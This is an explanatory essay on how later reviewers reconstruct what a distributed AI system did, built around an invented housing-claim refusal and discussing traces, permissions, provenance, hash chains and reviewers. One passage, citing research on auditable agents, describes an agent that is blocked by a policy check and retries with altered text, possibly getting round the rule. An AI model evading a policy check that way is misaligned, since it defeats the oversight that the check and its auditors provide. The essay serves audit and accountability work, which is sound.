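# Institutional legibility of distributed AI systems

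## The parts of a distributed AI system and the people who ask about it later

An AI system is institutionally legible when people who were not present can establish from its records which system acted in a particular case, what it did, for whom, and on what authority. Legibility is mostly a problem in distributed AI systems, whose outcomes depend on several models, tools, data stores, permission checks and people working together. Tallam (2026) argues in *The Khipu Problem* that AI governance is still based on the idea of one bounded model, although the answer that reaches the public may come from many parts at once. The paper is a conceptual preprint by a single author at the company KamiwazaAI and, like much of the theory in this young field, offers definitions and arguments but no measurements.

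In this invented case, a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide claims for housing support. The agency keeps the documents, a contractor runs the software that connects the system's parts, and a model company hosts the language models. When a woman applied, nine stored documents were relevant to her claim. The system used five: the application form, the tenancy agreement, two payslips and a bank statement. It could have read two more but did not: a letter in which the landlord corrects the rent, and last year's decision on an earlier claim. It did not have permission to read the other two, a medical report and a note in a social worker's file. It also looked up her income in the tax office's register. The main model then failed to answer in time, so a fallback model wrote a refusal, which a clerk approved after six seconds.

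Fourteen months later, an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, asks the agency why it refused the claim. The clerk has left, and the model company has retired the model that wrote the refusal.

### What each part did and what it left behind

The run starts with the harness, the program that calls the model, runs its tool calls and usually writes the record of the run. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) calls roughly the same thing "scaffolding" and includes extra prompts, memory, tool access and planning routines in it. In the housing case, the harness assembled the model's instructions, set the time limit that the main model overran, and picked the replacement. A trace is any data that a component leaves behind about its activity. The harness's trace is probably the fullest, because most steps pass through the harness. The contractor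 holds that trace, so the agency has to ask for it.

Even the fullest record can be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at four US universities, reports that traces often omit retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents, or represent them only weakly. In one example, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The record shows the query and the email. It omits that a policy check blocked a first version, that the agent tried again with altered text, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor with that record cannot tell whether the email passed the check the first time or the agent found a way around the rule. In the housing case, too, a record could easily show that a model wrote a refusal without showing that another model had the job first.

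Memory is the store of notes that a harness carries over from earlier runs. Suppose the housing system had a note from a phone enquiry the applicant made in the spring, and the harness added it to the model's instructions. The note may well survive for fourteen months, but later runs can overwrite it, and the store shows only its current contents. To know what the note contained on the day of the refusal, the ombudsman needs a saved version or a log of changes. Chan and colleagues suggest logging how an agent manages its memory, partly for reasons like this.

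The retrieval layer searches the stored documents and passes some of them to the model. It selected the five documents on which the refusal was based, though it wrote none of the refusal's text. Its records depend on settings that someone chose long before the claim arrived. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common field names for this kind of monitoring data. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the only field required for every retrieval is the name of the operation. The search text and the list of documents found are opt-in, with a warning that the search text may contain sensitive information. The retrieval conventions have no field for documents that the search held back.

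If the contractor turned on all the logging, the trace lists the identifiers and relevance scores of five documents and omits the other four. The missing documents include the landlord's letter, which the system was allowed to read, and the medical report, which it was not. The trace doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal to the ombudsman. Failing to read the letter suggests a bad search, whereas the medical report was closed to the system under a rule that someone may have had good reasons to make.

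That rule is part of the authorization boundary, the limit on what a user, agent or tool may read or do. The agency's own IT department holds the permission settings. If the system had tried and failed to open the medical report, there would be an entry for the attempt. But many searches filter out forbidden documents beforehand, so there is no attempt and no entry. The agency would then have to use its old permission settings, if it kept them, to work out what the system could see that day.

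A tool is an outside system that the AI system calls to get something done, here the tax office's income register. Chan and colleagues note that a tool's provider knows only about the traffic with its own service, while the deployer (whoever operates the AI system and serves it to users) can generally see all the outputs. So the tax office can confirm when someone using the agency's credentials asked about this applicant and what figure the register returned, but it doesn't know that a housing claim depended on the answer.

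The model takes the assembled text and produces new text. A model of this kind keeps no record of its own calls, so its trace is whatever the harness and the model company recorded. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is fairly helpful for recording the fallback. It counts a timeout as a type of error and has separate fields for the model the harness requested and the model that generated the response, though the second field is only recommended. That field can matter even when nothing goes wrong. OpenTelemetry's sample values are "gpt-4" for the request and "gpt-4-0613", a dated version, for the response. Here too, recording the instructions and messages given to the model is opt-in, so a contractor who kept the default settings could name the fallback model but have no copy of the text it was given. All these conventions are still in development, and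 OpenTelemetry has since moved the fields to a separate repository, so a later reader may also need to know which edition the contractor followed.

The model company may have had its own copy of the exchange. Chan and colleagues found that companies hosting models increasingly offered business customers arrangements with no logging, or with deletion after a set time, though Google's no-logging arrangement at the time still kept logs for 72 hours. Customers have good confidentiality reasons to want these arrangements, but they make it less likely that a copy still exists when someone asks for it fourteen months later.

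The last two parts are the policy check and the human approval. A policy check is a software rule that lets a step through, stops it or sends it to a person. The housing system had one that sent every refusal to a clerk. The check's trace should record its outcome and the version of the rule that applied. The clerk's approval left a user name and two timestamps six seconds apart in the agency's case system. Six seconds is too short to read five documents, but he might have read them that morning in another window. Tallam observes that a person can redirect a whole run and leave only a small local trace. A person can also leave a tidy approval without having changed anything, and the clerk could have told the ombudsman whether he had done so.

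So the traces of one refusal are split among the agency, the contractor, the model company and the tax office. Nian and colleagues treat this as normal for systems that several parties run together, where no single party may hold the complete trace. They add that people routinely copy an agent's output into reports and emails, and the data about how it was produced is lost. For example, the applicant has only her refusal letter, which includes none of the other traces.

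### From traces to evidence

Several words for kept information have different meanings. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of the events that occur in an organisation's systems and networks. A draft of NIST's *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023) widens this to include services and cloud environments, where most of the housing system runs. In practice, a log is a long list of timestamped entries. All logs are traces, but some traces are not logs, such as a half-finished draft in a database or a leftover copy of a payslip.

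NIST uses "record" loosely there, for anything written down. Archivists use the word more narrowly. The UN Archives glossary, following a 2016 international standard, defines a record as information that a person or organisation creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, in the course of business or to meet legal obligations. The Society of American Archivists defines it more simply as stored information "used as an extension of human memory or to support accountability", and warns that the legal meaning varies with the law that applies. Under both definitions, someone has to keep the information for a purpose. If the contractor's log overwrites itself every thirty days, it is a trace but not a record. For an AI system, the record that matters is the account someone keeps of one episode for later use. An episode is a bounded span of work by models, tools and people that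 ends in one consequential outcome.

The Society's dictionary quotes McGovern and Samuels, who wrote in 1997 that data become records when content, context and structure "are tied together". In the housing case, the agency could collect every trace from all four holders and still not have a record, because someone must first establish that the register query at 14:02, the timeout at 14:03 and the approval at 14:05 belong to the same claim.

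The UN Archives glossary defines evidence as the documentation of a transaction. Lawyers and auditors use the word more strictly, for material that bears on a question someone is asking, so the same item can be strong evidence for one question and weak evidence for another. The approval entry is good evidence that somebody clicked a button under the clerk's name and poor evidence that anybody reviewed the claim. In the glossary, a record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered, is reliable to the extent that it completely and accurately represents what happened, and is usable if people can locate, retrieve, present and interpret it. Interpretation was therefore part of the archivists' standard well before anyone applied the idea to AI. Of these qualities, it is the one engineers are most tempted to take for granted, because they can read their own logs.

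*PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), which introduces a family of web standards for provenance, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. The provenance of the rent figure in the refusal would show that the applicant uploaded the tenancy agreement, the retrieval layer selected it, and the fallback model copied the figure into the letter. With this record, the ombudsman would quickly notice that the landlord's correction was never part of the process.

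A hash chain protects a record against quiet changes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and changing a single character of the data gives a different fingerprint. In a hash chain each entry carries the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone at the agency later changed the clerk's six seconds to six minutes, the fingerprint of that entry would no longer match the copy in the next one, and anyone who recalculated it would see the break. Nian and colleagues rank the available protections on four levels:

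- no protection at all;
- append-only storage, where nobody can delete or reorder entries;
- hash chains;
- digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the original system.

A person who controls the whole file can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it, and the chain will not show the change unless someone else holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. A chain also cannot correct an entry that was false when the harness wrote it, or supply one the harness never wrote.

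### Who asks, and what they want to know

The ombudsman is one example of a later reader, meaning anyone who must judge a run from its record without having been there. Tallam names new teams, customers, regulators, courts and affected people, and complains that much audit design assumes a cooperative reader who already knows the architecture and the local vocabulary. The complaint seems fair. The differences in how these people would read the same file are also easy to underestimate.

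New staff at the agency are the friendliest readers and perhaps the most frequent. They want to know what an entry means and whether the fault is still there. If the contractor's log marks the fallback with a code that only staff from the clerk's time understood, they can't find out, even with full access and good intentions.

An auditor works from a checklist, which Nian and colleagues reduce to what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. In the housing claim, the compliance question might be whether the agency's rules allow a fallback model to write refusals at all. A regulator would care less about this one applicant than about how many refusals the fallback model wrote that month and whether clerks approved all of them within seconds. Answering those questions means comparing thousands of runs, which is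 only possible if the agency recorded them all in the same way.

A court has to decide whether the refusal was lawful and who is responsible for it. It needs to know who had the power to refuse, whether the clerk exercised that power by clicking, and whether the agency can show that nobody has altered the file since. Each side will use the file to argue against the other, so an explanation that rests on an engineer's memory is likely to be challenged.

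The applicant wants to know why she lost and whether the landlord's letter would have changed the result. She has the most at stake and the least access of anyone, and the reason she lost is the hardest thing to recover from a log. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), a preprint that sets out requirements for AI in institutions, argues that an audit trail pieced together from logs is evidence of a system's behaviour but leaves out its reasoning. It proposes a system that records its reasoning as it runs. This is a claim about design rather than a measured result, but the housing case supports the point about logs. A complete list of events would show that the letter went unread, but not what the model would have written if it had read it.

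All these requests involve two questions, and Tallam's paper centers on the difference between them. The first is what the system did. It refused a claim based on five documents and an income figure, and with some luck the contractor's log can still show that. The second is what the system was: which model was running, under which instructions, with what permissions and memory, on whose behalf, and whether the clerk was a working part of the system or only signed at the end.

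## What is being reviewed: a component, a run or an organisation

Before the ombudsman can say what the system was, someone has to decide where it begins and ends. The system could be the fallback model that wrote the refusal, the run that produced it that afternoon, or the agency together with its suppliers. Researchers faced a similar choice long before language models existed, when they studied crews whose work no single person could do. Their approach, distributed cognition, treats remembering and calculating as things that people and equipment can do together. Tallam's argument draws on this approach.

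### How a crew computes and a cockpit remembers

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist, studied navigation aboard US Navy ships in the 1980s. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats the whole navigation team as the system that computes, and argues that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing their members. One person can usually navigate a ship alone, but Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that near a port the calculations may be more than any individual can manage, so a team takes over.

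Charles Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describes a routine that up to ten people on the ship in Hutchins's book repeat about every three minutes. Two operators, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through a telescopic device, read the compass direction of each from a scale, and report the numbers over an intercom. A recorder on the bridge writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud, and a plotter draws them on the chart.

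Suppose an operator reads a bearing of 045 for a lighthouse, which means that the lighthouse lies to the north-east. The ship must then be somewhere on a line running south-west from the lighthouse. A bearing on another landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. Two bearings are enough because each is one equation in the two unknowns of the ship's position. A third bearing provides a check, because in practice the three lines form a small triangle, and a misread bearing makes it larger.

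No one on the navigation team works out the position alone. The operator may treat a bearing as three digits and never think about the direction they stand for. The plotter comes closest, but he relies on numbers that other people read and a chart based on other people's surveys. Bazerman adds that no one on the team knows everything that is going on at any moment.

Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error in these teams, yet the teams caught and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves. An inspector would have missed the errors by looking only at the finished positions, and the corrections by watching only the operators. The teams caught their errors partly because sailors start with the simplest job and move up along the path that the information takes, so whoever receives a number has usually done the job that produced it. The housing clerk had no such experience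 of the retrieval layer, and probably nothing on his screen showed that the landlord's letter existed. The ships are therefore a good reason to look at the whole crew, but an AI system and its clerk can't be assumed to catch mistakes as well as the sailors did.

A crew can also reorganise itself without anyone planning it. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, followed a team that lost an important piece of navigational equipment while entering a harbour. After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a stable new way of working. Hutchins argues that the organisation found this solution before any of its members did, because each was adapting to their own task. This is only one incident, but it suggests a problem for later reviewers, since even interviews with every member that evening might not have produced an accurate description of how the team had worked.

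Equipment can do part of the work too. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins gives a simplified account of landing an MD-80 airliner, drawing on more than 100 flights he observed. The lowest safe speed depends on the aircraft's weight and on how far the crew has extended the wing flaps and slats. About half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the weight, say 121,600 pounds, and takes out the printed card for 122,000 pounds. Both pilots then slide small markers, called speed bugs, around the edges of their airspeed dials to match the card: 227 knots with the flaps and slats retracted, 128 for landing, and two speeds in between. After that, they only have to see which marker the needle is approaching.

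Hutchins rejects the usual description of the speed bugs as a memory aid, because they don't improve the pilots' memories. He argues that the cockpit as a whole now remembers the speeds, by a different process. Anyone who wanted to know the next day which speeds the crew had used would need the card and the positions of the bugs, since the pilots may never have memorised the numbers. The bug settings also apply to only one approach.

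Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, generalise these observations into the principle that the boundary of a cognitive process depends on which elements work together in it, wherever they are. The elements can also be far apart in time, as when the contractor's old search settings shaped the housing refusal. They add that the boundary of one individual is sometimes the right one.

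They also give an example of what a narrower view can miss. In newer cockpits, a digital tape replaced the round airspeed dial. The tape shows the airspeed, but its designers had inadvertently removed features of the dial that pilots relied on. Pilots rarely think of speed as a number and mostly judge it by the needle's position. A review of the instrument alone would probably have passed the tape.

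### Joint causes without a joint mind

Some philosophers go further and say that the equipment can be part of a mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in a notebook, and Inga, who remembers the same address. Otto always has the notebook with him and trusts what is written in it, so it does for him what memory does for Inga. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up.

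Adams and Aizawa object in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that a thing can be closely coupled to a cognitive process without being part of it. A pencil helps a mathematician do a sum, but it doesn't do arithmetic. They also argue that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on one, whereas thoughts have meaning without such agreement.

The housing claim doesn't depend on who is right. Even if the retrieval layer is no more part of a mind than the pencil is, the refusal depended on it, because a search that returned the landlord's letter would have given the fallback model a different text to work from. The refusal may also have depended on the time limit, the permission settings and the clerk. Adams and Aizawa accept that things outside the head can affect the result, and the ombudsman needs nothing more. Hutchins makes no special commitment about what goes on inside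 each crew member, and Tallam leaves AI consciousness and moral standing open. Tallam could probably drop the word "cognitive" from "distributed cognitive episode" without weakening the argument.

Joint causation is also a problem, because it has no natural boundary. Even the electricity company contributed to the refusal. A reviewer needs to set some boundary before working out how much each step contributed, which is a separate and difficult job.

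### The episode and its eight fields

Tallam's boundary is the episode, which here includes context and policy as well as models, tools and people. The paper writes it as a list of eight items:

e = ⟨i, q, a, b, s, ρ, o, T⟩

For the refusal, a complete list would look roughly like this.

| Field | What it covers | The housing claim |
|---|---|---|
| i, identity | What ties the steps together | One run number shared by the search, the register query, the timeout, the draft and the approval |
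| q, requester | Whom the system acted for | The agency's claims office, after the woman applied |
| a, authority path | The requests, delegations and approvals behind the action | The agency's power to decide claims, its instruction to the contractor to run the system, and the clerk's approval |
| b, boundary | The limits in force at the time | The permission settings that closed two documents, and the rule that sent refusals to a clerk |
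| s, evidential scope | What the system used, could have used, and could not see | Used: five documents and the income figure. Unused: the landlord's letter and last year's decision. Barred: the medical report and the social worker's note |
| ρ, runtime lineage | What ran, and what changed during the run | The main model until it timed out at 14:03, then the fallback model, with their instructions, settings and any memory notes |
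| o, outcome | The result that mattered | A refusal of housing support, approved at 14:05 |
| T, traces | What survives of the run | The contractor's trace, the agency's permission settings and approval entry, the tax office's query log, and any copy at the model company |

Tallam presents the list as the minimum that later reviewers often need, and doesn't assume that existing systems store it in this form. Some fields take judgement to fill in. The woman asked for housing support, but the agency asked the system for a decision, so a record with a single "requester" field could reasonably contain either name.

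The traces also differ in kind from the other seven fields. If the contractor deletes a log next month, T changes, and so does the episode as the notation defines it, although nothing about that afternoon has changed. It is cleaner to treat the first seven fields as facts about the run and T as the evidence for them. Tallam does much the same later in the paper, where interpretive continuity, the survival of the means to read the traces as one episode, requires a reader to recover the first seven fields from T.

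### Choosing the unit

The episode is not always the right thing to review. Tallam's candidates run from small to large:

- the model;
- the runtime, meaning the software that carries out the run, with its models and settings;
- the episode;
- the governance workspace, the setting in which an institution assigns, reviews and settles such cases, here the agency's claims operation;
- the wider arrangement of organisations, people and systems around it.

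Reviewers should choose the smallest unit that still contains the causes and institutional relationships their judgement depends on. Three questions about the housing refusal show how this works.

If the question is whether the fallback model misreads tenancy agreements, the model is the right unit to review. A tester could give it several hundred agreements with known rents and count the mistakes, without involving the agency or the clerk. But the model company has retired the model, so it may no longer be available to test.

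To decide whether this refusal should stand, a reviewer needs to examine the whole episode, including the search that missed the landlord's correction. A review of the model alone would find nothing wrong, because it correctly copied the rent from the tenancy agreement it received. The whole agency would be too large a unit, since a low error rate across all claims would not reveal that this woman's rent figure is wrong.

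A reviewer can't tell from one six-second approval whether clerks at the agency really review refusals. The reviewer would need thousands of approvals, the number of cases each clerk handles in a day, and some idea of what happens to clerks who disagree with the system, so the review would have to cover the whole claims operation. If the agency pays its contractor for each completed claim, the review may have to include the contract as well.

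Distinguishing these units also clears up some arguments. The contractor can be right that the model worked even if the applicant is right that the system failed. Tallam thinks that in many disputes about AI agency, people are likewise attributing agency to different units without saying so.

However, the rule is hard to apply at the start of a review, because a reviewer has to know which causes matter before choosing a unit that contains them, and often finds that out only during the review. Someone who started with the fallback model would see that it had copied the rent correctly and have little reason to look further. To address this, Tallam says reviewers must be able to move between units, for example from an output to the runtime and from there to the episode. The rule is probably more useful near the end of a review, as a check on whether anything still outside the boundary would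 change the answer.

### Who answers, and where the episode begins

Existing law largely settles who is responsible. The agency refused the claim, so the agency answers for the refusal, whatever mix of models and contractors it used. There is no need to treat the episode as a new legal person, and Tallam expressly offers no general theory of legal responsibility.

The agency is accountable for the refusal, but to decide whether the refusal was wrong, the ombudsman has to know what the agency's system had read, what it was allowed to read and what the clerk did. The agency needs the same facts to defend itself or to recover its costs from the contractor. These facts matter less where an organisation must pay regardless of fault, though even then someone usually has to show that its system caused the harm.

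A more troubling objection is that somebody chooses where an episode begins and ends, and that choice can hide responsibility. Suppose the housing episode begins when the harness starts the run and ends with the approval. The clerk is then the only person in it and looks like the one to blame. The engineer who set the time limit, the official who allowed a fallback model to write refusals and the manager who decided how many cases a clerk should handle are all left out because they acted months earlier. The people who drew this boundary may not have meant to hide anyone's responsibility. It may just be the span that the harness covers with one run number, which the contractor's engineers chose for their own convenience.

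Widening the episode to include everyone creates the opposite difficulty. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed, and by whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. In the housing case, that means asking what the engineer could have known about the fallback model and whether the clerk had any real chance to read the file.

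Reviewing by episode can still cover these earlier choices if the agency treats them as episodes too. The decision to let the fallback model write refusals had its own requester, authority and outcome, and the record of the refusal can link to it. This keeps the refusal small enough to review while still identifying the people who shaped it in advance. The links take work to maintain, and they can't show how much blame each person deserves. They would at least let the ombudsman trace the refusal back to the official who approved the fallback, and ask what that official knew at the time.

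## What institutional legibility means

The links between episodes help the ombudsman only if someone from outside the agency can understand the records they lead to. Governments once had a similar problem with whole populations. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called this problem legibility and treated it as central to statecraft.

Early states knew very little about what their subjects owned or grew, and sometimes didn't know who they were. Officials gradually changed this by introducing permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land registers. Each replaced a complicated local practice with a standard one that a central office could record and monitor. Legibility in Scott's sense is this kind of simplification. It lets a state tax and conscript people, and also run public-health measures and give relief to the poor.

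In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott gives the example of a small road in Connecticut between the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, because each name tells them where the road goes. Four other towns nearby also have a Durham Road. This causes the locals no trouble, but an injured driver who tells an ambulance dispatcher that she is on the Durham Road may bleed to death while the dispatcher works out which one, so the state calls the road Route 77. The number contains less information than the local names, but a stranger can use it to identify the road.

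Scott compares such simplifications to abridged maps, which show only what interests the official observer. He adds that a map backed by state power can change the place it describes. A land register that officials draw up to find taxpayers also helps create a system of ownership, because its categories have the force of law.

### From governing people to reviewing institutions

Tallam applies "legibility" to later readers, often outside an institution, who are trying to understand its conduct, rather than to Scott's officials reading a population. Tallam's khipu problem, named after the knotted cords on which the Inca kept records, is that a record can survive after an institution has lost the ability to read it.

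Interpretive continuity is the absence of this problem for a given reader and a given episode. Tallam writes it as a test with two possible results:

IC_I(e) = 1 if reader I can recover i, q, a, b, s, ρ and o from T without relying on insiders' memory, and 0 otherwise.

The seven letters stand for the fields of the episode, from its identity to its outcome, and T stands for the traces that survive. The reader doesn't need to be able to replay the run.

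The same file can be legible to one reader but not to another. Suppose the contractor's log records the switch of models only as "FB2". The contractor's engineer understands the code, but the ombudsman doesn't. If the contractor adds a page explaining its codes, the ombudsman can follow the switch too, even though the log hasn't changed.

Tallam's paper is conceptual and doesn't apply the test to any real records. The reason to adopt the definition, if there is one, is that it separates cases that more familiar terms combine.

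### Four properties that are easy to confuse with it

Engineers use "observability" to mean being able to tell from a system's output data what is happening inside it. The housing system could be highly observable. At 14:03 an engineer sees a warning on her dashboard, watches the fallback model take over and decides that nothing needs fixing. She understands the dashboard because she built it. Fourteen months later the ombudsman receives the same data as a file full of codes, which is close to useless without the engineer to explain them.

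An explainable system can give reasons for its output that a person can follow. Suppose the refusal letter accurately explains that the rent on the tenancy agreement was above the limit for support. The applicant still can't tell from this explanation that the system never opened the landlord's letter, or who allowed a fallback model to write refusals. Tallam warns about persuasive explanations that obscure the authority behind an action, but accurate explanations can also leave that authority unclear.

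Transparency means letting people see inside a system. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing Without Knowing*, list ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. They object that people often assume seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. One of their examples is an organisation that answers a request for records by printing all of them, so that any incriminating page is hard to find among hundreds of reams of paper. The agency could do much the same by publishing the contractor's source code and every log from that month. Ananny and Crawford would prefer reviewers to examine how a system's people and software work together rather than look further inside one part, an approach close to reviewing an episode.

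A system can also be legible without being transparent. The agency could keep a file that the ombudsman fully understands and show it to nobody else. The applicant might prefer that, since the file contains her payslips.

Auditability is the closest of the four to legibility, and the difference depends on what the audit covers. An auditor who checks that every refusal has an approval entry and that the hash chain is unbroken can pass the agency's records without knowing what any one approval referred to. Tallam criticises audits like this, which check only whether the material still exists. Nian and colleagues' questions for an auditor, which include context and responsibility, already cover much of what legibility requires. If an audit answered all of them in a way outsiders could follow, Tallam's term would add little.

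### Missing, ambiguous and unreadable evidence

Institutions often have to act before they fully understand a case. Tallam distinguishes three conditions an institution may be in, because each calls for a different response.

Evidence is missing when the reader knows what kind of thing would fill the gap. For example, the agency may not have kept its permission settings from the day of the refusal, and the ombudsman would know to ask for a backup. The reader can recover the item, supplement it from elsewhere, or claim less. If no backup turns up, the ombudsman can still conclude that the system never read the landlord's letter, while leaving open whether it could have.

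Evidence is ambiguous when the item is there but people can reasonably disagree about what it means. The clerk's six-second approval is an example. The note from the applicant's phone enquiry would be another, because its presence in the fallback model's instructions wouldn't show that it affected the refusal. More searching may not settle either point. Tallam proposes reviewing, contesting or escalating ambiguous evidence, and preserving the disagreement if nobody can resolve it.

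Structurally unreadable evidence is worse, because the reader can't assemble it into one case. So far, a single run number ties the steps of the housing claim together. Suppose instead that the contractor's log has only a "job" number, and nobody now knows whether a job was one claim, one attempt at a claim, or a batch of claims. The applicant's name appears in two jobs, along with three register queries and one approval. In those six seconds the clerk may have approved her refusal alone or forty refusals. Every entry is intact, but the ombudsman can't establish what the clerk approved. When evidence is unreadable in this way, the response is to block, narrow or refuse the action, or to send it for a fuller review before anyone treats the outcome as settled.

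The ombudsman arrives too late to block anything, so the blocking rule matters mainly while a system is running. Tallam wants systems to fail closed, meaning that an action should not go through silently if accountability or appeal will matter and the system can't preserve enough of the episode for later readers. The system doesn't always have to stop. It can instead pass the case to a person, continue with narrower permissions, or mark the result as partial.

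At 14:03, a harness could check for things a later reader is likely to need, such as a run number on every step and a saved copy of the permission settings, and hold the refusal if they are missing. It can't predict what an ombudsman will understand fourteen months later.

### What blocking costs

Holding the refusal can harm the applicant. She gets no money while she waits, and if her rent is due on Friday, she may lose the home that the claim was about. A quick refusal that she could appeal might be better for her. In a system that sends out ambulances, a delay of a few minutes could easily do more harm than later confusion about who authorised the trip.

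As a rough test, blocking a decision is worthwhile when pH is greater than D, where p is the chance that the decision is wrong in a way that a fuller review would catch, H is the harm if the error stands, and D is the harm of waiting. If, for example, there is a 5 per cent chance of an error that would cost the applicant £10,000, the expected loss is £500. Blocking is then worthwhile if the delay costs her £100 but not if it costs her £800. Tallam accepts that delay by an institution is sometimes harmful, but the rule as written leaves out D.

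Experiments don't settle the matter either. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026), another preprint by Tallam, tests a related situation, in which a system answers from the documents it is allowed to read but may lack access to others that matter. Its 72 tasks use invented documents, and half of the tasks permit a partial answer. A simple scripted program that never mentioned gaps gave a false impression of completeness in all 58 tasks where the evidence was incomplete. Two other programs, which Tallam wrote to report gaps, never gave that false impression.

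One of those two blocked its answer whenever the task's rules required it and scored 100 per cent for correct answers. The other always answered but added a warning, and scored between 58 and 67 per cent. The benchmark counts a withheld answer as correct when the rules require a block, so the gap is largely due to the marking scheme. Tallam counts it as an error when a system wrongly declares its evidence incomplete, but none of the scores measures harm from delay. For the housing claim, the most useful finding is probably that a clear warning removed the false impression without a block.

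Tallam's *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes some systems as unable to tolerate a hard stop when their permissions fall short, and calls for a planned alternative with explicit accountability. The agency could pay the applicant provisional support, name an official who answers for the payment, and set a date for a full decision. This would reduce the harm of waiting without making an unreadable refusal final, but the agency would sometimes pay people who turn out not to qualify.

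### Why keeping traces may not be enough

The reasoning behind the khipu problem runs through most of Tallam's paper. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Many consequential outcomes come from several parts working together.
2. Judging such an outcome requires knowing how the parts were related.
3. Reading those relations from the traces takes knowledge that the traces don't contain.
4. That knowledge decays.
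5. So an institution that keeps only the traces can lose the ability to judge the outcome.

The agency's system clearly produces its outcomes through several parts. Tallam supports the general claim by citing research systems in which models call tools or divide work among agents. These examples show that such systems exist, but not how many real decisions they make. The concern applies less to an organisation whose staff occasionally question a single chatbot.

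The ombudsman needs to know how the parts of the system relate to each other, though a reviewer testing only the fallback model doesn't. The register query at 14:02 returned a figure for the applicant's income, but it is a reason for the refusal only if it reached the model that wrote the refusal. The log might contain the same entries even if the harness had discarded the figure when the main model timed out.

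Most of the disagreement is over the claim that reading takes outside knowledge. Traces can include much of their own explanation, such as plain field names and a run number on every step. But no record explains everything, because even to use a page of definitions, a reader must know the language and roughly what a timeout is. The important difference is how many people have the knowledge, since millions know what a timeout is but perhaps four people ever knew what the contractor meant by a job.

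Tallam doesn't measure decay, though it is plausible. In the housing case, the clerk left and the model company retired the model within fourteen months, but common technical vocabulary will last much longer. Outsiders may also be unable to read a record from the start. The applicant couldn't have understood the contractor's log even the day after she was refused. Decay explains how the agency, which could once read the log, later becomes unable to read it too.

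The argument therefore supports the modest conclusion that keeping traces doesn't guarantee that anyone can judge the outcome later. It doesn't establish how often reviews fail for this reason rather than because somebody deleted the log. It also doesn't show that institutions need the particular record-keeping systems Tallam proposes.

### Is unreadable evidence only missing metadata?

An engineer might reply that the problem is just missing metadata, which is data about other data, such as run numbers, version labels and definitions of fields. If the contractor had written down what a job was, the ombudsman would have no difficulty. On this view, unreadable evidence is ordinary missing evidence in which the missing item is a label, so the contractor needs a better logging standard rather than a new concept.

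Tallam's notation strengthens this objection because it defines an episode as unreadable whenever the institution can't reconstruct the relevant fields as one coherent case. Losing the permission settings would leave the boundary field empty, so the whole refusal would become unreadable, and the separate category of missing evidence would cover very little. The paper's prose gives a better definition, in which evidence is unreadable only if the institution has no stable way to say what kind of fact would settle the matter.

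Even under that narrower definition, the ombudsman can name a missing permission settings file and ask for it, but may not realise that there is anything to ask when nobody knows what a job was. The ombudsman could then naturally assume that one approval covers one refusal, and write a confident report that is wrong.

Readers have to interpret metadata too. A run number helps only if the reader knows when the contractor issued a new one. If it issued one after every timeout, this one claim has two numbers. The contractor should write that rule down as well, but every written rule relies on some understanding its readers already share.

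Still, the engineer is mostly right about prevention. If someone had recorded the right identifiers and definitions at the time, the ombudsman could probably have read the log with its job numbers. One of the contractor's former engineers might read the same log today and find only one definition missing. "Structurally unreadable" is therefore best understood as describing a reader's position. The term helps in deciding what that reader should do next, because a reviewer who can name the gap can try to fill it, while one who can't isn't ready to make findings.

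### One result for seven fields

The test for interpretive continuity also seems too coarse. If each of the seven fields scores 1 when the reader recovers it and 0 otherwise, the result is the product of the scores, so a single 0 makes the result 0. A file that lacks only the fallback model's settings therefore scores the same as an empty folder.

The standard is also demanding. If a reader could recover each of the seven fields in 90 per cent of an agency's episodes, and the failures were independent, only about 48 per cent of the episodes would pass (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

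Tallam says that readers needn't all recover everything equally well, but the formula doesn't allow for this. Reporting the fields separately would be more informative. The ombudsman might recover the requester and the outcome fully, the evidential scope in part, and the runtime lineage hardly at all. Averaging these would be a mistake, because a court that wants to know who had the power to refuse needs the authority path, however good the other records are.

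A yes-or-no result makes more sense once someone has specified both the reader and the question. For example, the ombudsman either can or can't tell from the file whether the system was allowed to read the landlord's letter. A harness that must hold or release a refusal also needs a definite answer. The formula doesn't check whether the reader's account is correct, and only tests with real readers could show how often it is.

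### Scott's warning about legibility

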